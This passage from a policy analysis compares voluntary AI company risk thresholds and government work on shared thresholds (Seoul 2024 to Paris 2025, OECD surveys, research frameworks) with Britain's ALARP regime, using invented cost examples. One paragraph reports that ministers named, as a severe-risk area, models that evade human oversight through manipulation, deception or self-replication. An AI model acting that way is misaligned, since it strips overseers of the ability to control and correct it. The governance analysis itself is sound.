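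Koessler and colleagues explain that, in the simplest version of a single risk threshold, a company can choose freely among safety measures as long as it brings the risk below the threshold before proceeding. In ALARP, as they describe it, regulators instead set two thresholds for the same risk, one above the other. The Commitments allow a company to set several thresholds, for example one for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, but do not require a second threshold for the same risk.

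Britain's maximum exposure limits for dangerous substances came with a duty to reduce exposure further below the limit. The Commitments have a counterpart to the limit but not to the duty, which would have created a middle region with little extra wording. HSE set the limits at what was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control, so without the duty, an employer with an easier task could have left workers breathing more of the substance than necessary. An AI company that sets one threshold for all its models creates a similar gap, since some models will be much easier to make safe than others.

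Signatories could therefore meet the commitments without a middle region. A company could assess its models, monitor how close they are to each threshold, invest in better methods and stop whenever it reached a limit, without reducing any risk already below the line. The best practices are the only partial exception.

### Two safeguard packages

An invented example shows how much avoidable risk could remain because this duty is missing. Suppose a company's threshold is a 1% yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack causing £1 billion of harm. Package A, a set of safeguards, would reduce the chance to 0.9%. Package B would reduce it to 0.2% but cost the company £5 million a year more than A.

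A satisfies the Commitments. The residual risk is below 1%, so paragraph IV allows the company to deploy the model. The company does not need B to stay below the threshold, so paragraph V gives it no reason to pay for B.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how a British employer would compare the packages. Its example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. Eliminating the risk would bring a benefit of about £9,300, which is the money value of these casualties multiplied by the yearly chance and by the plant's 25-year life. Because the explosion would be grave, HSE considers a disproportion factor of up to 10. It might therefore be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000, and an employer using a smaller factor would have to justify it.

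For the AI company, the yearly expected harm is the chance of the attack multiplied by £1 billion.

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the attack | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm per year | £9 million | £2 million |
| Extra cost per year | None | £5 million |
| Satisfies the Commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfies ALARP | No, while B is available | Yes, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

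Package B prevents £7 million of expected harm a year for £5 million. ALARP requires it, and so would the plain proportionality test that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants to use instead of gross disproportion. The two tests would differ only if B cost more than £7 million. If B cost an extra £20 million a year, for example, a company could refuse it under plain proportionality but would have to buy it under a disproportion factor of 3, which sets the limit at £21 million. A factor of 10 would set the limit at £70 million. The Commitments would allow the company to choose A at any of these prices for B.

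Under HSE's rules, the company could count as costs in its case its own expenses and the business it lost while installing the safeguards. It could not count costs that fall on other people, such as users who had to wait longer for the model, although AI companies often cite the value of wider access when discussing how cautious to be.

The figures assume that the company can estimate these risks accurately, which is doubtful. HSE warns that the inputs to such an analysis can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. If the true risk under A were a ninth higher than estimated, it would reach 1%, and the company would unknowingly have breached its threshold. Under B, the true risk could be almost five times the estimate without reaching 1%. A company monitoring "how close" its model was might notice how thin its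 margin was under A, but the Commitments would still leave it to decide whether to widen that margin.

Uncertainty also affects the case for B. If B prevented only a third of the expected harm, its benefit would be about £2.3 million a year and it would cost just over twice that. Plain proportionality would no longer require B, but a disproportion factor of 3 still would. Gross disproportion therefore gives some protection against a company underestimating a safeguard's benefit.

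The two schemes agree on risks above the line. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. A third package that left a 1.2% chance would fail under both the Commitments and ALARP, no matter how much cheaper it was than A.

### A stopping rule, a lower level and a burden of proof

The third feature is a stopping rule. If a threshold is a level of residual risk, a company below it may decline every further safeguard. The duty to reduce risk then ends at the threshold, and there is no rule for when to stop at some point below it. There is also no test for when a best practice has become too expensive to adopt.

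The companies accepted a proportionality test for public disclosure but not for safeguards. Under paragraph VII, they may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly identified this clause as a limit on the promise of transparency. The test resembles the one in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the 1949 case behind ALARP. A company is expected to publish unless what it would sacrifice is out of proportion to what society would gain, although the disproportion need not be gross. The word "disproportionate" appears nowhere else in the Commitments.

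If the threshold is a level of residual risk, the Commitments also lack the fourth feature, a lower level where active effort ends. They do exclude some risks, since the thresholds concern severe risks and every paragraph applies only to frontier AI. But the text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the frontier moves as models improve, as Koessler and colleagues point out. A model can therefore leave the scope of the Commitments because competitors have overtaken it, even if it is as dangerous as it was at release. HSE's broadly acceptable region depends on how small the risk is, so an older factory would not enter it because a newer and more dangerous one opened next door.

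The Commitments partly include the fifth feature, a burden on the duty-holder to show compliance. Companies promise to "demonstrate" how they have met the Commitments by publishing their safety frameworks. They should explain how they chose their thresholds and, where they cannot publish details, share them with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is more than many voluntary pledges ask for. But a framework mainly shows what a company plans to do, and the Commitments give nobody the power to reject it. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their adherence, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do. By contrast, a British employer who wants to depart from recognised good practice must satisfy HSE that the alternative is at least as effective.

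### What "unless adequately mitigated" could mean

The comparison so far has treated a threshold as a level of residual risk. Paragraph IV supports this, because it requires "residual risks" to stay below the thresholds. But Paragraph II requires companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and a company can apply that description before it adds any mitigations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the risk before mitigation inherent risk. The Commitments thus seem to use one threshold both to identify models that need mitigation and to judge whether the mitigation has worked.

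A note at the end of the text also allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them. The Effective Altruism Forum post shows that this is a footnote to the word "thresholds" in paragraph II. Companies may therefore use capability thresholds, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did when they signed. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found that companies' thresholds were largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

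Capability thresholds do not fit easily with paragraph IV. Suppose a company's threshold is the capability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and its model has that capability. Locking down the weights and screening users would make misuse less likely, but the model would stay past the threshold unless the company removed the capability. Koessler and colleagues describe how, in practice, companies let a risky activity go ahead if the model is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and "adequate safety measures" are in place.

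The choice of measure changes the number of regions.

| Position of the model | If the line is a level of residual risk | If the line is a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line before mitigation | The company may proceed | The company may proceed |
| Past the line before mitigation, but adequately mitigated | The risk is now below the line, and the company may proceed | The model is still past the line, and the company may proceed only while the mitigations are adequate |
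| Past the line, with no adequate mitigation | The company may not proceed | The company may not proceed |

If the line is defined by residual risk, there are two regions, because an adequately mitigated model falls below the line, whereas a line defined by capabilities arguably creates three. The middle region then lies above the line and contains models that are tolerated only if adequately mitigated, much as HSE tolerates a risk only if the operator controls it properly. The capability line would correspond to HSE's lower boundary, where serious control of the risk begins, and the intolerable line would be the point at which no available mitigation is adequate. This is an interpretation, since the signatories did not describe their thresholds in British terms.

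British rules on dangerous substances could have caused the same confusion, but HSE used two names for the two kinds of limit, whereas the Commitments use "thresholds" for both kinds of line. Both limits were concentrations in the air that an employer could measure. Exceeding a maximum exposure limit was intolerable. Some substances instead had an occupational exposure standard, a level at which HSE judged the risk to workers to be minimal, close to the broadly acceptable region or within it. Exposure could occasionally rise above the standard as long as the employer brought it back down as soon as was reasonably practicable.

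The Commitments do not require companies to set red lines in the strict sense, meaning limits that hold whatever the mitigations. In the UK government's press release, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed agreement on "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly quoted her without those last three words, which made a conditional line sound absolute.

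If there is a middle region above the capability line, the word "adequately" determines how much mitigation is enough there, as ALARP does in Britain. The Commitments do not define the word. It could require a company to bring the risk back to roughly what it accepted from models just below the line. It could require the safeguards the company listed in advance, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Or it could require every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Only this last reading would create a middle region like the British one, but it fits paragraph IV least well, because a company meets that paragraph's requirement once residual risks are below the threshold.

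Suppose the company in the two-package example defined its line as the ability to carry out the £1 billion attack, and its model had this ability. Package A would be adequate if the company accepted a 0.9% yearly chance of the attack, or if A contained the safeguards on the company's list. Under ALARP, A would be inadequate as long as B was available at £5 million a year. Two companies with identical models, capability thresholds and safeguards could therefore disagree about whether they were allowed to deploy.

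Later assessments have tried to close this gap by calling for reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, says developers should explain why the residual risk stays within their tolerance when a model has passed a capability threshold but has the required safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation before mitigation and an analysis of residual risk, or a safety case, afterwards. This would let a critic check whether the mitigations met the company's own tolerance, but not whether the company had rejected a cheap safeguard that could have reduced the risk much further. To check that, the critic would also need the company to list the safeguards it rejected and explain why.

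## Governments' work on shared thresholds, May 2024 to February 2025

On 22 May 2024, a day after the companies promised to set their own limits, ministers in Seoul promised to work on limits that countries could share. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the full text of their Ministerial Statement. In paragraph W3, the ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify risk thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025.

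Ministers could have kept this cautious promise without adopting any thresholds. The UK government described it more firmly in a press release issued the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds for the first time.

### "Severe" risks and "intolerable" risks

The thresholds in the Ministerial Statement mark the point at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A model past that point needs mitigation, but the statement does not rule out building or releasing it. The words "intolerable" and "unacceptable" do not appear in the statement. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, made the same distinction in the UK government press release, saying that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "set thresholds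 where risks become severe".

The Ministerial Statement lacks the first of the five features, an upper limit that benefits cannot override, because it has no equivalent of paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments. For example, if a model could give a terrorist group serious help with a biological weapon, and this crossed a threshold set by governments, the developer would need appropriate safeguards. If no safeguard worked, the developer's own pledge in paragraph IV would forbid deployment.

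A threshold for severe risk is closer to the lower boundary of HSE's middle region, where serious control of a risk begins. The match is poor, because people treat the risks below HSE's boundary as trivial, and a risk can fall short of severe and still be far from trivial. For these lesser risks, ministers offered only paragraph 1.1, in which they called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and encouraged developers to try to prevent, mitigate and remedy harm. This applies both above and below the threshold, but it creates no duty, and ministers gave no test for when a developer has done enough.

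Together, the two Seoul texts come closer to a middle region than either does alone, because a risk could be severe enough to need mitigation without being intolerable. The invented company's own threshold is a 1% yearly chance of an attack causing £1 billion of harm. Suppose its new model had a 3% chance, and governments had agreed that a chance above 0.5% before mitigation was severe. Package A, which reduces the chance to 0.9%, would satisfy the company's threshold. But if "appropriate" mitigation meant bringing the risk back below the severe level, only Package B, which reduces the chance to 0.2%, would be appropriate. The range between 0.5% and 1% would then have a lower and an upper boundary, like HSE's middle region. However, ministers did not define "appropriate", and neither text ensures that a government's threshold would be lower than a company's.

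Press coverage blurred the difference between the two kinds of threshold. Computer Weekly called the governments' thresholds "red lines" in its headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, although these thresholds depend on mitigations.

### Two capability areas, and China's absence

The Ministerial Statement names two areas where a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Paragraph 1.3 concerns models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting themselves without human approval. In this second area, ministers included a model's propensity to evade oversight as well as its ability to do so. They also acknowledged the need for more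 data on highly agentic models, which act with little human direction.

Ministers did not specify how much help with a weapon would count as meaningful, or how reliably a model would have to evade oversight. They left this work for the following nine months. Their criteria for assessing risk went beyond these two areas to include existing safeguards, how well those safeguards withstand attack, the wider system in which a developer installs the model, and how many people the model reaches. An assessment on all these criteria would come close to measuring residual risk.

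Ministers also recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. This relates to the fifth feature, the developer's burden to show compliance. The ministers' statement goes further than the companies' promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, but ministers did not commit to requiring evaluations or acting on the results.

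MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Chinese representatives attended the ministerial meetings but that China did not join the agreements. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as at Bletchley. The day before that meeting, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the Seoul Commitments, promising to set its own risk thresholds.

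### The OECD's public consultation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI on 26 July 2024 and closed it on 1 October, after extending the deadline by three weeks. The launch notice, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, lists the Seoul pledges first among its examples of recent work on thresholds.

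The notice borrowed a definition from the US standards agency NIST, under which thresholds are values that trigger a response, action or escalation. The OECD added that thresholds could help determine when systems present "unacceptable risks or risks that demand enhanced scrutiny and mitigation measures". The term "threshold" therefore covered both the companies' line, where they would stop, and the ministers' line, where mitigation becomes necessary. One of the six questions was about what requirements governments should impose on systems that exceed a threshold, but none was about what the developer of a system below it should do.

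Forty-five people responded, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed their answers alongside an expert survey. Much of the discussion was about training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Twenty-six respondents thought a compute threshold should be used only alongside other types of threshold. Nineteen discussed capability thresholds and 13 discussed risk thresholds, although one respondent objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. For systems past a threshold, 15 wanted continuous monitoring and testing, and 10 wanted detailed mitigations.

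### The expert survey and the British structure

In the expert survey, which ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked respondents about almost all of the British scheme. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". They could skip any statement, so the number of respondents varies by statement.

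Question 7 asked how many thresholds there should be. Six of its statements bear on HSE's three regions.

| Statement | Mean agreement | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| There should be a risk threshold above which the level of risk is unacceptable | 1.25 | 120 |
| There should be a risk threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable, so that no additional mitigations are needed | 0.91 | 120 |
| Between those two thresholds, AI companies should keep risk as low as reasonably practicable | 0.90 | 120 |
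| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 | 119 |
| Risk thresholds should come in two tiers, an unacceptable level and a broadly acceptable one | 0.02 | 116 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 | 116 |

The ALARP statement came with an explanation of the British stopping rule, under which companies must add mitigations "unless their costs are grossly disproportionate to their benefits", so respondents could see that they were rating a continuing duty with a limit. Their mean of 0.90 is close to "somewhat agree", and the statement was not among the five that divided them most. The statement on broadly acceptable risk is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's later proposal than to current British law, which has no stopping point at that level of risk.

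Respondents supported an upper line, a lower line and ALARP between them, but were neutral on having two tiers, even though an upper and a lower line amount to the same thing. The most likely explanation is the wording, since someone who wanted three or four tiers could accept both lines and still reject a statement that there should be two. Several participants commented that the best number depends on context. The low score for a single threshold may reflect not only a wish for more tiers but also the strong support (1.22) for separate thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage.

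Many respondents had no view on the number of tiers. Schuett and colleagues report that 23.6% neither agreed nor disagreed with two tiers and 9.3% did not know, about a third in total. These percentages are consistent with a base of 161 people, but only 116 responded to the statement, so the share of those 116 with no view was probably nearer 46%.

The ALARP statement treated the two thresholds as given and offered no alternative to gross disproportion. Respondents who would have preferred plain proportionality, or the duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" from the European Commission's draft AI Act, could not choose either. The result therefore shows that these experts found a middle region with the British rule acceptable, but not that they preferred this rule to others.

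### What the experts thought about using the lines

Respondents agreed that some level of risk is unacceptable, but split evenly (0.00) on a statement that, because current estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block deployment. They agreed strongly (1.49) that a company should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold, though HSE would not accept further scrutiny alone.

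Respondents were more willing to pause development when the threshold was a capability. The mean was 0.83 for pausing if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company has no adequate mitigations, which is similar to what paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments requires. For red lines, the mean was 1.27. But respondents also agreed (1.13) that it is still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities. The Commitments and the Ministerial Statement both rely on this kind of judgement when they use the words "adequately" and "appropriate".

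Respondents moderately supported three ways of setting a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Using cost-benefit analysis to set an upper limit would depart from British practice. Respondents wanted a lower boundary but were neutral (−0.02) on relying on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. HSE explains its own lower boundary by comparing it with everyday risks.

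Of the survey's 98 statements, respondents most strongly rejected the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), which is the arrangement in the Seoul Commitments. They also rejected leaving thresholds to companies for now and to governments later (−1.03), and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56), and nearly as strongly that governments should be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). On the fifth feature, the experts therefore wanted an arrangement much closer to the British one than either Seoul text provides.

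Companies would bear the cost of any such regime, and private-sector respondents supported parts of it less than others did. Their mean agreement score for notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They were neutral (−0.08) on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while others agreed (0.70). Schuett and colleagues do not list ALARP among the statements on which the sectors differed.

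The sample limits how much these results can show. Only 21.6% of participants who named their sector came from the private sector, and nearly a third of those who named a country lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the terms differently. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and they acknowledge that it may have given the impression that thresholds were desirable. Four participants thought the fixed answers did not suit people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

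The full findings also came too late for the Paris summit. Schuett and colleagues published them in August 2025, six months after it, and mentioned the experts' support for ALARP only in the detailed discussion of risk thresholds. In the executive summary, they wrote that experts were uncertain about the number of tiers, but left out the experts' support for a duty to reduce risk between two of them.

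Some officials and experts saw preliminary results earlier, at a meeting of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024. The OECD (2024) meeting summary lists the agreement on involving many parties and on having several types of threshold, but omits ALARP. Participants questioned when thresholds are the right tool. They suggested that a threshold might suit a risk that rises sharply past a certain value, as with speed limits, but not every other case.

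Some of the experts at the meeting also separated two questions that thresholds tend to combine: how large a risk is, which is a matter for evidence, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a normative choice. One project proposed for 2025 was a survey of red lines in high-risk industries, to identify those that were technically achievable and politically feasible. The discussion instead settled on scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop and affect particular sectors.

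### The safety institutes' statement of November 2024

Six days later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies that test and study advanced AI, met for the first time in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the event as a technical-level working meeting leading up to the Paris summit. Its outputs included the network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office had coordinated the statement with the UK, and one track was to discuss how to advance this work before Paris.

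The joint statement lists six qualities of a good risk assessment but sets no threshold. It mentions thresholds under the first quality, which is that an assessment should be "actionable". An assessor might, for instance, compare an estimated risk with "tolerance levels or thresholds". An institute or developer can also define its risk tolerance in advance, so that a given level of risk leads to a particular set of mitigations. The network suggested illustrating this link with example scenarios but gave none.

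"Tolerance" is closer to British usage than "severe" is, and the network also wanted mitigations to be "proportionate and effective". Requiring proportionate mitigations could establish when a developer may stop adding them, but only if the requirement specified what they must be proportionate to. The network may have meant that bigger risks call for stronger measures, but a developer could not use that principle to decide when the next measure costs too much.

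Another passage comes closer to a continuing duty, as it calls on developers and assessors to assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life and monitor them after release. Unlike the Seoul Commitments, which direct mitigation towards staying within a threshold, this passage mentions no threshold, so it could apply to a risk already below one. However, its words "as appropriate" leave the amount of mitigation open.

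The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was less strict about the upper limit on risk than the companies had been. Each member kept the flexibility to make its own "risk-benefit trade-offs" under domestic and international frameworks. A member could therefore decide that a system's benefits justified exceeding a tolerance level, whereas HSE does not let benefits justify a risk above its intolerable line.

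The network named the agreements it was following up, including the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which leaders had agreed to cooperate on safety science, and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It did not name the Ministerial Statement, in which governments had promised to work on thresholds, a promise the Statement of Intent does not contain.

### The Paris session on thresholds

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, governments and companies discussed thresholds at a two-hour official side event at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris (OECD, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, 2025). The OECD organised it with the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government soon renamed the AI Security Institute.

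The organisers' account, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, lists the participants as representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries and people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), the EU AI Office, and two organisations that assess AI risks, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence.

Participants disagreed mainly about how much the two older industries, which both state acceptable risk as a probability, could serve as a model for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have an average of one such failure a century. Some doubted that anyone could set a comparable figure for frontier AI. The systems are new and keep changing, there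 are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

British history only partly supports the reply. HSE published tolerable levels of nuclear risk in 1988, after Britain had run reactors for decades. But the objection is to precise probabilities, and the middle region of the British framework does not depend on them, as HSE's exposure limits for dangerous substances show. A developer could likewise look for further safeguards, and justify rejecting them, before anyone had agreed on a figure like aviation's.

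Participants found capability thresholds more practical, because developers and governments can test models against them. They saw that it was difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, since different ways of modelling how harm occurs had led to different thresholds. Developers had nonetheless converged on similar areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Participants warned against applying one standard to all of these, since cybercrime is well established and the risks of autonomy are newer. They also warned that the convergence might be groupthink.

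In their account, the organisers describe a threshold as a pre-defined point above which additional mitigations are necessary. Schuett and colleagues had used nearly the same definition in their survey. The definition places no duty on developers below that point. If governments set the threshold at HSE's lower boundary, the definition would require mitigation throughout the middle region, but with no rule for how much. If they set it at the intolerable line, the definition would give developers no reason to act on any tolerable risk. The organisers' account does not make clear which they meant. They also describe companies' thresholds as levels at which risks would be "unacceptable", which fits only the intolerable line.

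The organisers ended the session by inviting further research on questions in three areas. On measurement, they asked how to evaluate each type of threshold, how to stop developers from gaming it, and how to reward responsible risk management. On coordination, they asked how AI specialists and experts from other fields could work together and build consensus. On response, they asked what effective governance of thresholds would look like and what should happen when a model crosses one. Rewarding responsible risk management could in principle include rewarding a developer for going below a threshold, but the organisers did not ask directly about risk below thresholds. They described the discussion as the start of an urgent process. It took place nearly nine months after ministers had set their ambition and days before the summit.

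### The Paris statement and the missing proposals

The summit on 10 and 11 February produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The AI policy publication Transformer published a full draft of the statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. The draft does not mention thresholds or any plan to develop them.

The draft has one short passage on safety. Participants would praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and continue work on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. The draft does not mention chemical and biological weapons or the evasion of human oversight, the two areas ministers had singled out in Seoul. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was a wasted opportunity to build on the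 earlier summits.

The final statement kept the draft's title and its sentence on making the AI ecosystem more diverse, which Business Standard quoted. The newspaper reported that 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, although the UK had co-chaired the Seoul summit.

Neither the draft nor the safety institutes' joint statement contains a proposed threshold, and the organisers of the Paris session were still asking how to measure one. The ambition in paragraph W3 therefore seems not to have been met by its deadline. In January 2026, the UK's technology department was still being asked in Parliament whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. In the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said his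 department's role was to promote responsible AI innovation and uptake. He treated "defining thresholds for harm" from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as part of managing the risks of those weapons.

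## Researchers' proposals for the region below the line, 2024 to 2026

Researchers began working out how AI thresholds might operate before governments held their consultation, and they continued after the Paris summit ended without shared thresholds. In their proposals, they explain in detail how a developer should stay below an intolerable line, but offer much less on what it should do after reaching it.

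### What could fill the middle tier

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues presented the British framework as one version of a more general design, in which two thresholds create a middle tier where the risk is acceptable on some condition. The condition could be that the risk is ALARP, that the developer uses the best available technology, that the people exposed to the risk have consented, or that the developer has notified its board or a regulator.

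A policy with two thresholds includes a duty to keep reducing risk only if the condition that applies between them imposes one. The invented company in the earlier example could leave a 0.9% yearly chance of a £1 billion attack (Package A) or pay more to reduce it to 0.2% (Package B). A duty to notify would let the company keep A once it had given notice. A duty to use the best available technology could require B even at an extra £100 million a year, although ALARP would let the company refuse B at that price. No company could meet a duty to obtain consent for a pandemic risk, because a pandemic could kill anyone.

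Koessler and colleagues note that ALARP may ensure continuous efforts to reduce risk, but they do not choose among these conditions for AI. Their main advice is that companies should first define a risk threshold and then use it to set a capability threshold. To do this, a company should map how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, starting with a few important scenarios, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. The company then bases its decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates.

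This advice would give capability thresholds a better basis, but it would not create a middle region. A company could follow it without ever asking what another safeguard would achieve for a model below the threshold. The risk model might contain the answer, but the company would need to consult it only when setting or revising its thresholds.

The advice also weakens the upper limit. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. If a company finds that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its risk threshold does, they accept that the company could leave the capability threshold unchanged because the capability brings substantial benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the risk estimate. HSE would not generally accept either reason for exceeding its intolerable line. Koessler and colleagues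 are more lenient because a strict rule based on an unreliable number could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

### Three value judgements behind any line

Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a threshold has to settle three trade-offs. One is how much harm to accept in return for a technology's benefits. Maritime regulators settled this by using aviation as a benchmark, because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI, because many of its benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may not appear in any company's revenue.

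A regulator also has to decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. It can set a more lenient threshold where safety is expensive, or it can fix the upper threshold regardless of cost and apply ALARP below it. Under the second approach, costs affect what the developer must do but not the maximum risk that society accepts. This approach is also easier to check, because the developer has to justify rejecting any safeguard, whereas a single threshold with cost built in shows outsiders only the final number.

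The remaining trade-off is between false alarms and missed dangers. A stricter threshold leaves a margin of safety, and Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin for more serious and less reversible harms. The Dutch nuclear regulator similarly makes its limit a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000.

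Regulators have set very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels put the same two limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Both countries have a middle band between the limits, but the whole Swiss band is below the British one. An AI regulator copying another industry's figures would still have to choose which industry and which country to copy.

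### A risk budget that developers may spend

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) show how a company could apply a risk threshold day to day. The company first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger such as a model's score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, which measure how well its safeguards work. It pairs each danger level with a minimum level of control. If a model reaches a danger level and the company cannot achieve the matching level of control, the company must pause development.

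In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company wants to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Experts conclude that a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, would need a certain grade of security for the company to stay within that tolerance. To link test scores to real-world harm, a company could ask experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise criminals' chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that making this link is still difficult.

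They compare the risk tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities, up to the limit. This is the opposite of ALARP, which doesn't entitle a developer to the risk that remains below the line. If a company found a cheap way to make its model harder to steal, under the budget it could use the improvement to justify a more capable model, bringing the total risk back up to the limit. Under ALARP, it would have to adopt the improvement even if it had no plans for a more capable model, and if it later built one, it would have to look again for reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

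The budget sets a fixed limit because Campos and colleagues worry that without a stated tolerance, a company will let risk rise indefinitely as its models improve. They also point out that few safeguards exist against the most serious AI risks, so developers control these risks mainly by limiting capabilities. ALARP adds little where there are no further safeguards to adopt, unless regulators also count withholding a capability as a safeguard.

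Campos and colleagues suggest that companies keep a register listing each risk, the person responsible for it, its level before and after mitigation, the indicators and an action plan. They do not suggest recording rejected safeguards, which an auditor would need to see to judge whether the company had passed up a cheap improvement.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) defines risk mitigation as reducing risk until it is acceptable, but leaves open what makes a risk acceptable. The criterion could be ALARP, so standard risk management is compatible with a middle region, even though this definition also sounds like stopping at a line. A risk budget that developers may use in full is incompatible with such a region because it doesn't require them to reduce risk below the limit.

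### A margin of safety below the severe level

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds in response to the Seoul Commitments. They wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because data on catastrophic AI risks is scarce and the aim is to prevent the harm from ever happening.

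They therefore draw the intolerable line early. They distinguish between detectable, substantial and severe increases in risk, and recommend placing the line at roughly the substantial level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one of their tests is whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, for example from 10% to 35%. They consider intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify them. They also want some thresholds to disregard a model's safeguards, because users could get round virtually all safeguards at the time. Such thresholds are stricter than the Seoul wording, which treats severe risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

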